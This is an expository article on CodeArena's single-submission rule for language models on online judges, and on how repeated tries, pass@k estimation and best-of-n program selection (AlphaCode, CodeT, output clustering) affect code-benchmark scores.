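# Attempt Limits and Separate Accounts for Language Models on Programming-Evaluation Platforms

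## Online judges and the rule that CodeArena adopted

An online judge is a system that runs submitted programs on stored test cases and returns a verdict on each one. Contest organisers use online judges to rank entrants, and teachers use them to mark coursework. Researchers also use them to measure how well large language models, AI systems that generate text and code, can program.

*CodeArena* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform of the same name on which a language model may submit only one solution per problem, while people may submit as often as they like. The platform also keeps models and people on separate accounts. The submission limit affects what a score means, because a solver is more likely to get a problem right at least once with many tries than with one.

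### From problem statement to verdict

Kurnia, Lim and Cheang introduced the term "online judge" in 2001, but Stanford University had such a system in 1961, according to *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2016). The survey divides a judge's work into submission, assessment and scoring. At submission, the judge compiles the program if necessary and checks that it will run. During assessment, the judge runs the program on every test case and checks that each run finishes without an error, stays within the time and memory limits, and produces output that fits the problem's rules. Scoring combines these results into one mark. The International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, treats a program as either right or wrong, whereas the International Olympiad in Informatics, for secondary school pupils, gives partial marks.

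To illustrate the steps, suppose a problem asks for a program that reads a number n, then n integers, and prints the largest integer. The integers may be negative, n may be as high as 200,000, and the program must finish within one second. A public example below the problem statement shows that for the integers 4, 9 and 2, the right output is 9. The judge also stores twenty hidden tests that the solver (the person or AI system whose ability a score describes) cannot see. Judges hide these tests because a solver who knew them could write a program that just prints the stored answers.

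Three programs for this problem get different verdicts. Program A keeps the largest number so far in a variable that starts at zero. It prints 9 on the public example, so it looks correct. But on a hidden test with the integers −5, −2 and −8, it prints 0 instead of −2, and the judge returns "wrong answer". Program B compares every integer with every other integer. Its output is always right, but 200,000 integers require about 40 billion comparisons, so the judge stops it after one second and returns "time limit exceeded". Program C starts its variable at the first integer in the list and goes through the rest once. It passes all twenty hidden tests, so the judge accepts it.

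Judges word their verdicts differently. The team manual for DOMjudge, a judge for programming contests, lists CORRECT for a program that passed every test, TIMELIMIT for one that ran too long, and COMPILER-ERROR for one that failed to compile.

Suppose a language model wrote all three programs. Each program a model generates is a sample, whether or not anyone submits it. A submission, also called a "try" or an "attempt", is one program that a solver sends to the judge for a verdict. If the person operating the model sends only program C, there are three samples and one submission, and the judge has no record of A or B. If the operator sends A, B and C in turn, there are three submissions, and the judge records two failures before the success. The model has then solved the problem on a platform that counts any success. On a platform that accepts only one submission, the model has failed because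 the operator sent A first, even though it also wrote a correct program.

A run is one pass of a solver through the whole problem set. With 100 problems and one submission for each, a run yields 100 verdicts, and the pass rate is the share of problems that count as solved. A second run would need 100 new submissions and could give a different pass rate even with the same model, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

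### How CodeArena works

Du and colleagues built CodeArena on DMOJ, an open-source contest platform and archive of programming problems, many of them from past national and international olympiads. They wanted to make it easier for scripts to submit programs. Existing judges had no convenient interface for this, so researchers had resorted to Selenium, a tool that automates a web browser. Du and colleagues also criticized existing tests of language models because test problems leak into training data and most benchmarks record a final score but discard the programs behind it.

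A registered CodeArena user generates a secret token, which identifies the account, and can then send web requests to list the problems, fetch one, submit a program, look up its result and read the current ranking. PyPI's *CodeArena Python SDK* documents the platform's Python library, which reduces a submission to one line of code that gives the problem, the programming language and the program text. A script can therefore send a thousand programs with little more effort than one, so a limit on submissions is more pressing than on a site where users have to paste in each program by hand.

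Du and colleagues sort users into three groups with different permissions:

- Benchmark Curators create and maintain the problems and test cases. In practice the platform's administrator fills this role.
- Code Generators submit solutions. They can be language models or human programmers.
- Data Readers browse and download the stored solutions.

The Code Generator fetches a problem statement, has the model write a solution and sends it to CodeArena, which immediately returns an identification number that the user can later use to look up the outcome. CodeArena runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or hostile code can do no damage. It saves the result of every test case along with measurements such as running time, and updates the user's Dynamic Points, a score that depends partly on how other users did on the same problems. A program earns points only if it passes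 all the test cases.

Users can also send a prompt instead of a program. CodeArena then calls the language model and runs the code it returns, so the platform, rather than the model's operator, controls how many programs the model writes.

CodeArena's first problems came from two existing benchmarks, APPS and Mercury, and Du and colleagues planned to add new ones from the weekly contests of LeetCode and Codeforces, two large programming sites. Most such sites keep their test cases secret, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a small program for each problem that produces random inputs. They ran solutions known to be correct on these inputs and kept only the inputs on which all the solutions agreed. According to the version of the paper for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a problem needed more than 16 reference solutions and 100 valid test cases, which the generator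 had to produce within 360 seconds, and the tests together had to execute at least 60% of the lines in the reference solutions. Du and colleagues concede that automatically generated tests may miss cases. For instance, the faulty program A would pass if no test for the invented problem above consisted of negative integers alone.

Unlike the usual online judge, CodeArena makes all solutions and test cases public so that other researchers can study them and check the evaluation. The tests are therefore hidden only in that the problem statement omits them. An operator could download the tests, run several samples against them privately, and use the one submission on a sample that passes, or copy an accepted solution from the repository. Du and colleagues mention no delay before publication and no safeguard against either practice.

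### The rule and the reasons for it

Du and colleagues state the rule in two places. In their results section they write that each language model has a single attempt per problem on the "formal leaderboard". The fuller statement is in an appendix on the user groups, and it has four parts:

- CodeArena registers a dedicated account for selected language models.
- "Each LLM user is allowed a single attempt to solve each problem."
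- Human users have unlimited attempts.
- The platform stores all the solutions of human users in its data repository.

According to the appendix, the dedicated accounts are meant "to maintain fairness and distinguish between these sub-groups" (models and people). The single attempt is meant to keep "excessive or irresponsible submissions" from skewing the ranking by Dynamic Points, according to the results section.

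The second reason is easy to follow in outline, because a script that submits until something passes would climb a ranking without any improvement in the model behind it. The first is harder to assess. Separate accounts let a reader tell a model's record from a person's, but the paper does not explain why fairness between the two requires one try for the model and unlimited tries for the person. It also does not explain why people need unlimited tries, though practice and learning are obvious possibilities.

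CodeArena also reports no experiment on the rule, so the claim that the rule protects the ranking rests on reasoning alone. An experiment could have ranked the same models with one, five and twenty submissions per problem and compared the resulting orders, or measured how much Dynamic Points change when one account submits repeatedly.

Du and colleagues do not discuss best-of-n selection either, in which an operator has the model generate n samples and chooses one to submit without the judge's verdict. Because the rule counts only submissions, an operator who generates a hundred samples and submits one complies with it, as does an operator who generates and submits a single sample. Du and colleagues mention a single candidate solution per problem when describing their own workflow, which suggests that they did the latter, but the rule does not require other users to do the same. Prompt submission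 could prevent this selection, since CodeArena would then do the sampling itself, but the leaderboard does not require it.

### Submission caps in contest software

Contest software commonly lets organisers limit submissions. *Contest Management System* presents CMS, which its developers built for the 2012 International Olympiad in Informatics. In *Configuring a contest*, from the copy of the CMS manual on the German Informatik-Olympiade's site, the setting is called max_submission_number. An organiser can set it for a single problem, for the whole contest, or for both. CMS accepts a new submission only if it has already received fewer than the maximum from that user, so a maximum of one allows a single submission. An empty field means no limit.

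CMS also lets the organiser set a minimum number of seconds between two submissions, which slows a user down without limiting the total. The organiser can also restrict what contestants learn from each submission by marking some test cases as private and giving contestants a supply of tokens. A contestant who spends a token on a submission sees its results on the private tests too.

The cap's effect depends on how a contest turns several submissions into one mark. CMS has three methods, which correspond to the Olympiad's rules in different years. From 2013 to 2016, for example, a contestant's mark on a problem was the best mark among all submissions. Since 2017, the Olympiad has added up the best result on each part of the problem, even if those results come from different submissions. If the cap is one, all the methods give the same mark, since there is only one submission.

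Yandex, the Russian technology company, offers a similar limit on its contest platform. In Yandex's *Submission settings*, the organiser sets the maximum number of solutions that one participant may submit to the same problem. The limit does not apply to "upsolving", contestants' word for working on the problems after the contest has ended. Organisers can also choose verdicts that do not count as attempts. They might, for instance, exempt compilation errors. DOMjudge similarly adds no penalty time to a team's result for a compilation error by default.

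Du and colleagues do not say whether a program that fails to compile, or one that crashes because of a sandbox fault, uses up a model's single attempt on CodeArena. This matters more under a cap of one than under a cap of ten, because the model cannot submit again.

In both CMS and Yandex's platform, the cap belongs to a problem or a contest and applies equally to everyone who enters. The same seems to hold for DMOJ, the software underneath CodeArena. Context7's *DMOJ*, a machine-generated summary of the DMOJ code, includes a max_submissions value that an organiser sets when adding a problem to a contest, where zero means unlimited. A rule that gives models one try and people any number needs a further mechanism. An organiser could run two contests with the same problems and different caps, or could alter the software to check the account type before accepting a submission. Du and colleagues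 do not describe which mechanism they used. Either way, the software counts submissions per account, so the limit holds only if each model has one account.

### The 2024 leaderboard and the later versions of the paper

The leaderboard in the paper lists 19 language models, and no people, as of 30 July 2024. Du and colleagues registered the accounts and submitted the models' programs themselves as a demonstration, so no outside party with a stake in the ranking could test the rule's limits. DeepSeek-Coder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came first with 249.28 Dynamic Points and a pass rate of 90.63%. GPT-4o followed with 247.32 points and a pass rate of 89.06%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was third with a pass rate of 74.22%. CodeLlama-7b, a small model from Meta, came last with 6.25%. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are now only of historical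 interest.

All but one of the pass rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the set had 256 problems. If so, DeepSeek-Coder came first with 232 solved, and GPT-4o came second with 228.

Some of the lower places are surprising. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, solved 34.38% of the problems, fewer than Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, which solved 40.63%. Claude 3 Sonnet solved 8.98%, while the larger Claude 3 Opus solved 69.92%. The paper does not explain these results, but formatting is one possible cause. The prompt told each model to return only Python code and to treat every input as a string that the program must convert. A model that misread these instructions could fail many problems for reasons unrelated to its skill with algorithms. A person who made that mistake could correct the input handling after the first verdict and submit again, but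 a model account had only one submission per problem.

The wording of the rule is the same in all three main versions of the paper. Du and colleagues posted the first on the preprint server arXiv in March 2025. The second appeared that July among the system demonstrations in the proceedings of the ACL's annual meeting in Vienna. It added a ninth author and the passage on quality control. The current version dates from 30 October 2026.

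In the current version, Du and colleagues corrected the formula for one component of Dynamic Points and withdrew the scores of Codestral-22B, a coding model from Mistral. The two earlier versions had given it the same 77.43 points and 14.84% pass rate as the much smaller Mistral-7B. They now describe the Codestral figures as wrong and impossible to verify again, and have left that row blank. They also removed a remark that most closed models "adhere to the scaling law", the expectation that larger models perform better. In the twenty months between the first version and the current one, they added no test of the single-submission rule and no further argument for it.

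It is unclear whether CodeArena still accepts submissions. PyPI (2024), the public index of Python packages, lists the platform's library as last released on 15 July 2024, and the library's example code points to a different web address from the one in the paper. The release date is weak evidence that submissions have stopped, since a working library may need no updates. The paper's chart of Dynamic Points stops at 30 November 2024, and the October 2026 revision did not extend it. A search for newer results may instead turn up Code Arena, a separate platform that scores models by human votes on what they build. LMArena presented it in *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*.

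## How repeated submissions raise a pass rate

Without CodeArena's limit, an operator could raise a model's pass rate by submitting programs until one passed. The increase would depend on the number of attempts and on how much the model's chance of passing varies between problems.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Let p be the probability that one sample passes a problem's hidden tests, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the model writes each sample afresh, with no knowledge of the others, two samples both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and k samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one of them passes. The probability of solving the problem within k tries is therefore:

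1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, printed three problems along with the value of p for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The easiest asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list. The next asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, and the hardest for a function that undoes a rotation of the characters in a string, three at a time. The formula gives these chances of success:

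| Problem | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84.5% | over 99.9% |
| Undo the rotation | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Average | 35.8% | 63.1% | 79.8% |

Every column uses the same Codex model, and p is constant along each row. The bottom row is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes the hidden tests, averaged over the three problems.

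The average pass rate doesn't show which problems benefit from extra tries. Suppose a larger set in which the model has a 0.9 chance of solving each of half the problems on a single try, and a 0.1 chance for each of the rest. With one try, the expected pass rate is 50%. With ten tries, the model solves nearly all of the first half and 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, of the second half, so the pass rate is about 83%. About 28 of the 33 points gained come from problems the model usually fails on a single try.

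A model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any try would score about 50% with one try and 99.9% with ten independent tries. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest would score 50% no matter how many tries it had. Calculating a ten-try pass rate from a one-try pass rate therefore requires knowing the model's chance of solving each problem.

For the same reason, extra tries can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others, while a second has a probability of p = 0.3 of solving any given problem on each try. The first model leads by 60% to 30% with one try, but the second leads by 97% to 60% with ten tries each.

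Repeated submissions can raise a model's pass rate only if its programs vary. Operators control this variation with a setting called temperature, and higher values make the model's choice of words more random. Du and colleagues ran the open models on CodeArena's leaderboard at a temperature of 0.7, so a second submission would usually have been a different program with another chance of passing.

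### Estimating pass@k from a batch of samples

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from samples. The obvious way is to generate k samples for each problem and check whether any of them passes. That is correct on average, but it yields only a yes or a no per problem, and the result can change a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number of samples, n, and count the number c that pass. They used n = 200 for values of k up to 100. Their estimate for one problem is:

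1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k from the failures alone. The fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no correct program. If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a correct program and the estimate is 1. Averaging these estimates over problems gives the estimated pass@k.

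Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and two are correct, so n = 10 and c = 2. The pass@5 estimate is the fraction of groups of five that contain at least one correct program. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups, C(8, 5) = 56 contain only incorrect programs, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

A simpler method is to estimate p as 2/10 and put it into the earlier formula, which gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672. This naive estimate is biased, meaning that it is wrong on average, although a single example cannot show it. If p really is 0.2, then 0.672 happens to be the true pass@5, and the naive formula looks like the better of the two. But ten samples from such a model will not always include exactly two correct ones:

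| Correct among ten | Chance if p = 0.2 | Naive formula | Chen and colleagues' estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| Average over all counts | | 0.594 | 0.672 |

Over many batches, the naive formula averages 0.594, while the estimator averages exactly the true value. The naive average is too low because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens as p increases, so a batch with too few successes lowers the estimate more than a batch with too many raises it.

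Chen and colleagues explain the same fault in terms of draws. The naive formula is equivalent to drawing k programs from the batch and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failure can come up twice. Their estimator never draws a program twice. Any k different programs from the batch are k independent tries, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so averaging over all such sets gives an estimate with the right expected value.

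The bias shrinks as n grows, but in the paper's simulation a little remains even when n is more than five times k. An evaluator using the naive formula could therefore report a higher score just by generating more samples.

When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, the share of samples that pass. *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark paper, notes that most code models report pass@1 but that n varies widely. It reports that the testers of StarCoder, an open code model, drew 200 samples per problem from open models and 20 from models they reached through a company's interface. A large n makes a pass@1 figure steadier but does not raise it, because the figure is an average of single tries. A reader needs to know k to tell whether extra tries have raised a score.

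### Where the measure came from

Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a paper on turning pseudocode into working C++. Pseudocode describes a program line by line in ordinary language. *SPoC* does not use the term pass@k, and it reports a different measure, the "success rate at B", which is the share of programs that a system gets right within a budget of B trials.

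In each trial, the system may compile one program and run it on the public tests. Its translation model generates up to 100 versions of each line, and the system searches the combinations, starting with the most probable. Once a program passes the public tests or the trials run out, the system submits one final program, which must also pass the hidden tests. With 100 trials, the best method succeeded on 44.7% of the programs, compared with 25.6% for the most probable translation alone (24.6% in the paper's introduction).

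A solver in SPoC can try many programs on the public tests but only one on the hidden tests. In pass@k, as Chen and colleagues define it, all k samples are run on the tests that decide the score. CodeArena's rule would allow SPoC's procedure, which is a form of best-of-n selection, but would forbid pass@k if the solver had to submit every sample.

Kulal and colleagues also found that, on problems their system had not seen in training, 44.8% of the programs had at least one line for which none of the 100 proposed versions was correct. For those programs p was effectively zero, so unlimited trials could have solved at most 55.2% of the programs.

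### Measured gains

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short, handwritten programming problems. The largest version, with 12 billion parameters, had a pass@1 of 28.8%, a pass@10 of 46.8% and a pass@100 of 72.3% (the abstract gives 70.2% for 100 samples). Part of that gain comes from tuning. They recommend choosing the best temperature for each k, because variety helps when only one sample has to work. For a smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100. Pass rates reported for the same model at different values of k can therefore come from different temperature settings.

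"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports results for Codex on APPS, one of the two benchmarks from which CodeArena took its first problems. Given an example of the required format, Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems with one sample and 25.0% with a thousand. On the competition problems, the figures were 0.02% and 3.2%. The temperature was 0.6 throughout. According to the paper, a lower temperature might have improved the one-sample results, so the gains from extra samples are probably somewhat overstated.

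Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used many more samples in *Large Language Monkeys*. They call the share of problems solved by at least one sample "coverage", which for programming tasks is the same as pass@k. On a set of competition problems, coverage for Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. For many of the larger models, each tenfold increase in samples added a roughly similar amount to coverage. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of these problems even with 10,000 samples.

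The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" concerns SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub projects in which a model must edit the project's code until its tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each, where an attempt was a whole session of reading and editing files. With 250 separate attempts at each problem, it solved 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time, a combination of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

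These are old models, and a stronger one has less to gain on easy problems because p is already close to 1. The effect persists on harder problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) collected 584 problems from leading contests and converted each model's results into a rating on the scale used by Codeforces. On that scale, a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals their rating. OpenAI's o4-mini at medium reasoning effort was rated 1793 with one try and 2334 with ten.

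Zheng and colleagues found some of the largest gains from repeated tries on game theory, "greedy" problems (in which a program makes the best immediate choice at every step) and problems with many separate cases. A solver can often guess the answer to such problems without proving it, so more tries give it more chances to guess correctly. o4-mini solved none of the hardest problems, those rated above 3000, even with ten tries. Its chance of solving one on a single try may still have been above zero, since a model with a 0.1% chance per try would fail all ten tries 99% of the time.

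The experiment began with a gap between two ratings for o4-mini. OpenAI had reported 2719, while Zheng and colleagues got 2116 for the high reasoning setting. Among human contestants, 2719 is in the top 0.1% and 2116 is in the top 1.5%. OpenAI had allowed the model several tries and a terminal where it could run its own code, while Zheng and colleagues had allowed neither. Extra tries brought the medium setting to within about 400 points of OpenAI's figure, so they suspect that the terminal explains most of the remaining gap. They did not test this by adding a terminal to the same setup, and they stopped at three tries for the high setting because each pass cost about $200.

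*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of a similar size on two related tasks. The paper introduced UOJ-Bench, built from submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese site where users can "hack" an accepted program by finding an input on which it fails. In one task, models try to hack programs in this way. In the other, they repair faulty programs by changing no more than a tenth of the code. The harder version of each task uses programs that had passed all the site's standard tests before a user found the fault.

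With one try, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, since superseded, hacked 44% of these programs and repaired 48%. With up to 100 independent tries, it hacked 93 out of 100 and repaired 41 out of 50. The one-try figures come from the full sets of 1,046 programs for hacking and 216 for repair, and the others come from random subsets, so the differences are approximate, particularly for repair.

One of the programs that survived 100 hacking attempts fails only if a sum over many parts of the input is an exact multiple of 998,244,353. Few inputs satisfy that condition, so a model that has not worked out the program's structure is unlikely to find one by chance.

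Xu and colleagues report only one-try results for writing programs from scratch, the task closest to CodeArena's. Gemini solved 39% of 672 problems on that task. Its gain from repeated tries on the other two tasks is therefore only indirect evidence of how repeated submission would affect a leaderboard like CodeArena's.

Xu and colleagues ran a cheaper model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, up to 20,000 times on each problem for about $1 per problem. At that price, cost does little to limit attempts, so a platform that wants to limit them needs a rule.

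### Tries that use the results of earlier ones

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds only for independent tries, in which the model starts over each time. Someone who submits to an online judge usually learns something from the verdict. In the earlier example of finding the largest integer, the writer of program B would know from "time limit exceeded" to look for a faster method, and the writer of program A might think of negative numbers after seeing "wrong answer".

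Feedback can change the chance of success from one try to the next. If the first try succeeds with probability p1, and the second with probability p2 once the first has failed, the chance of solving the problem within two tries is p1 + (1 − p1) × p2. If p1 is 40% and the second try is independent with the same chance, the total is 64%. If an error message raises the second chance to 60%, the total is 76%. The 12-point difference measures how well the solver uses the message, which pass@2 does not capture.

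Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 exercises in six programming languages, allows this second kind of try. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model edits the files it receives, and a script runs the exercise's tests. If any fail, the model receives the errors and tries again. The main score is the pass rate after the second try. This score deliberately combines the ability to write a program with the ability to correct one, so it is neither a pass@1 nor a pass@2 figure.

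Feedback helps with some tasks more than others. Brown and colleagues kept all their attempts separate but expected that test results would improve later ones. Xu and colleagues have since compared separate attempts with attempts that use feedback, over ten tries with GPT-OSS-120B. The model did much better at repair when it saw the result of each failed patch, but it did about as well at hacking with ten fresh starts.

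The difference probably comes from how much each kind of failure reveals. A failed hack shows only that the program is correct on one more input, which helps little in finding an input it gets wrong, whereas a failed repair came back with the test it failed, including the expected output.

Such detailed feedback can make hidden tests useless. Suppose the judge for the largest-integer problem revealed the input and right answer of the first test that a program failed. The solver could store that answer in the program, submit it again, and learn the next one. With twenty hidden tests, the program would pass by the twenty-first submission, even if it never compared two numbers. UOJ-Bench's limit on changes makes this harder because a patch has little room for stored answers. An ordinary verdict such as "wrong answer" reveals much less, but the solver can still use it to decide whether to stop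 or try again.

### When a pass@k figure is inflated

A pass@k score, with k greater than one, is inflated only when someone presents it as a one-try score or compares it with another solver's one-try score. The inflation is the solver's pass@k minus its own pass@1. In the set with half the problems at p = 0.9 and half at p = 0.1, a ten-try score presented as a one-try score is inflated by 33 points. Where later tries use feedback, as in Aider Polyglot, the final pass rate replaces pass@k in this definition.

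Repeated attempts can inflate a pass rate without anyone being dishonest. Brown and colleagues state clearly that DeepSeek solved 56% of SWE-bench Lite with 250 attempts, while the rival system solved 43% with one. Their comparison shows that many attempts with a weak model can beat one attempt with a strong system. It would be unfair as a ranking of the two systems, because the rival might also have solved more with 250 attempts. DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt, so its score in such a ranking would be inflated by 40 points.

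The definition also applies to people. If a person on CodeArena solves a problem on the sixth submission and a model fails it on its only submission, ranking the two together inflates the person's score. The July 2024 leaderboard avoided this problem only because it listed no people.

Some researchers would object to the word "inflation", because pass@k measures whether a model can solve a problem within k attempts. Programmers rarely get everything right the first time, and Chen and colleagues argue that generating many samples and keeping one that passes the tests approximates the usual cycle of attempts and bug fixes. Repeated attempts can also be cheaper. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the problems for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. A company with a reliable set of tests would be right to choose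 the five cheap attempts, and pass@5 is the figure it needs.

This argument is good whenever the user can recognise a correct answer. In UOJ-Bench's hacking task, for example, the site can check automatically whether an input breaks a program, so 99 failed attempts do no harm if the hundredth works. Without such a check, a model may produce a correct answer in one of its attempts, but nobody can tell which one it is.

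Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematical word problems. When they increased the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But accuracy with the best of their ordinary methods for picking a final answer, such as taking the most common one, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

On an online judge, hidden tests determine which of a solver's submissions is accepted. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. A solver with unlimited submissions has that oracle during the contest, but not afterwards, when it faces a new problem without a judge. The pass@k figure is therefore accurate for the model combined with the judge and overstates how well the model performs alone.

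Pass@k also becomes less useful for comparing models when k is very large. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing would solve every problem with unlimited samples, so all such models would tie at 100%. Pass@k is therefore informative only when k is stated and small enough to be practical, and a ranking must use the same k for every entrant. A limit of one submission per problem meets these conditions, but so does a limit of ten.

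Repeated submissions also make it more likely that faulty tests will accept a wrong program. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, a solver that submits 100 of them independently has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results for the same program on different runs, so some programs passed only by luck. Leaving out those problems hardly changed the study's results. On CodeArena, each extra submission would be another chance to find a gap in the automatically generated tests.

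## How choosing among many samples raises the score of one submission

CodeArena's rule still allows best-of-n selection, because it limits submissions and not samples. The method that picks the program to submit is the selector.

The gain depends on the selector. Suppose each sample has a 5% chance of passing the hidden tests. If the operator picks one of 100 samples at random, the chance of success is still 5%. A perfect selector would succeed whenever at least one of the 100 was correct, which happens 99.4% of the time. Best-of-n selection can therefore raise a one-submission score to pass@n at most. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026), a paper on generating code for chip design, describes the aim of selection as turning pass@k into accuracy on a single attempt.

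### AlphaCode and the limit of ten submissions

Large-scale sampling followed by selection goes back to AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem and submitted at most ten. To vary the programs, Li and colleagues had it write half in Python and half in C++, and put random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompt.

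"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" reports scores in the form 10@100k, which means ten submissions chosen from 100,000 samples. According to the paper, the limit on submissions stops a system from trying an unreasonable number of programs on the hidden tests. The paper also says that scores rise with the number of samples, so two scores are comparable only if that number is the same.

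On a set of 117 problems, AlphaCode's best version gave these results with at most ten submissions per problem:

| Samples per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% |

The gain comes entirely from having more programs to choose from. When Li and colleagues picked the ten submissions at random, the solve rate stayed flat as the number of samples grew.

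"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" reports a simulation of AlphaCode's entry in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021. With at most ten submissions per problem, an average of 54.3% of participants ranked above AlphaCode. Without that limit, the figure fell only to 48.8%, even though AlphaCode used an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, up from 2.4. The improvement was small partly because Codeforces penalises wrong submissions.

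### How the selectors work

The simplest selector runs every sample on the public examples in the problem statement and discards those that fail. In the largest-integer problem from the first section, it discards none of them, because programs A (which starts at zero), B (which compares every pair) and C (which is correct) all print 9 for the integers 4, 9 and 2.

Public examples are more useful on harder problems, where most samples fail them. Suppose 1% of 10,000 samples are correct, and a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing the public example. The 100 correct programs pass, along with about 495 wrong ones. A random pick from the programs that pass is correct 17% of the time, instead of 1%. Averaged over problems, only 0.73% of the programs from AlphaCode's largest model passed the public examples, so this filter removed more than 99% of them, but it could still leave tens of thousands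 for a single problem.

Li and colleagues set out earlier results for Codex on the APPS benchmark that show how much the filter can do for a single submission:

| APPS difficulty | One random sample | One sample chosen from 1,000 with public examples | All 1,000 submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 25.02% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 3.70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | 3.23% |

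On the introductory problems, the filter achieved about 89% of the gain that 999 extra submissions would have brought. A solver that obeyed CodeArena's rule could thus have scored nearly as well as one that ignored it. However, some of the accepted programs were probably wrong. Li and colleagues checked by hand one accepted program from their own model for each of 50 APPS problems, and found that 60% were incorrect.

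Operators who need more tests can ask the model to write them, but the model may also get the expected outputs wrong. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method of the same name that deals with this by looking for agreement between programs and tests. The method groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and submits a program from the group with the highest product.

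In the CodeT paper's example, a problem asks for the square of a number. Two programs pass tests 1, 2 and 3, so their group scores 2 programs × 3 tests = 6. A third program passes tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT picks one of the first two programs even though the third passes more tests, because some of those tests may be wrong.

CodeT raised a Codex model's one-submission score on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8% by choosing from 100 samples. Two submissions chosen this way solved 75.1% of the problems, about as many as ten random ones (74.9%). The method relies on wrong programs rarely agreeing with each other, which can fail when one mistake is common. If most samples for the largest-integer problem started the running maximum at zero, and the model's tests contained no list of negative numbers, CodeT could give program A a high score and choose it.

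Clustering by output doesn't require expected answers. The operator generates test inputs, runs all the programs on them, and groups programs that print the same outputs into clusters. Given the integers −5, −2 and −8, program A prints 0, while B and C print −2. These outputs don't show which answer is right, but if most samples print −2, the selector picks from that cluster. B is slow, but it stays in the same cluster as C unless one of the inputs is long enough to reveal this.

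AlphaCode filtered its programs on the public examples and then clustered the rest. It did best when it submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this works because correct programs behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways. This reasoning fails when correct programs are very rare. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to generate 5,000 programs for each part of the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. Random submissions scored 300.10 points out of 600, and submissions from the largest clusters scored 299.87.

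Clustering also needs inputs on which correct and incorrect programs give different outputs, and random inputs often fail to separate them. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for such inputs. The model receives two candidate programs, can run them, and writes a small program that generates an input. During training, its reward was 1 if the candidates gave different outputs on a valid input, 0 if their outputs matched, and -1 if the input was invalid.

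The test used 64 samples per problem from Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and counted only one submission per problem. On OJBench, a set of difficult contest problems, a random sample was right 37.1% of the time. Voting on randomly generated inputs raised this to 44.2%, and voting on the trained model's inputs raised it to 48.6%. On the easier LiveCodeBench, the figures were 74.7%, 78.9% and 82.9%.

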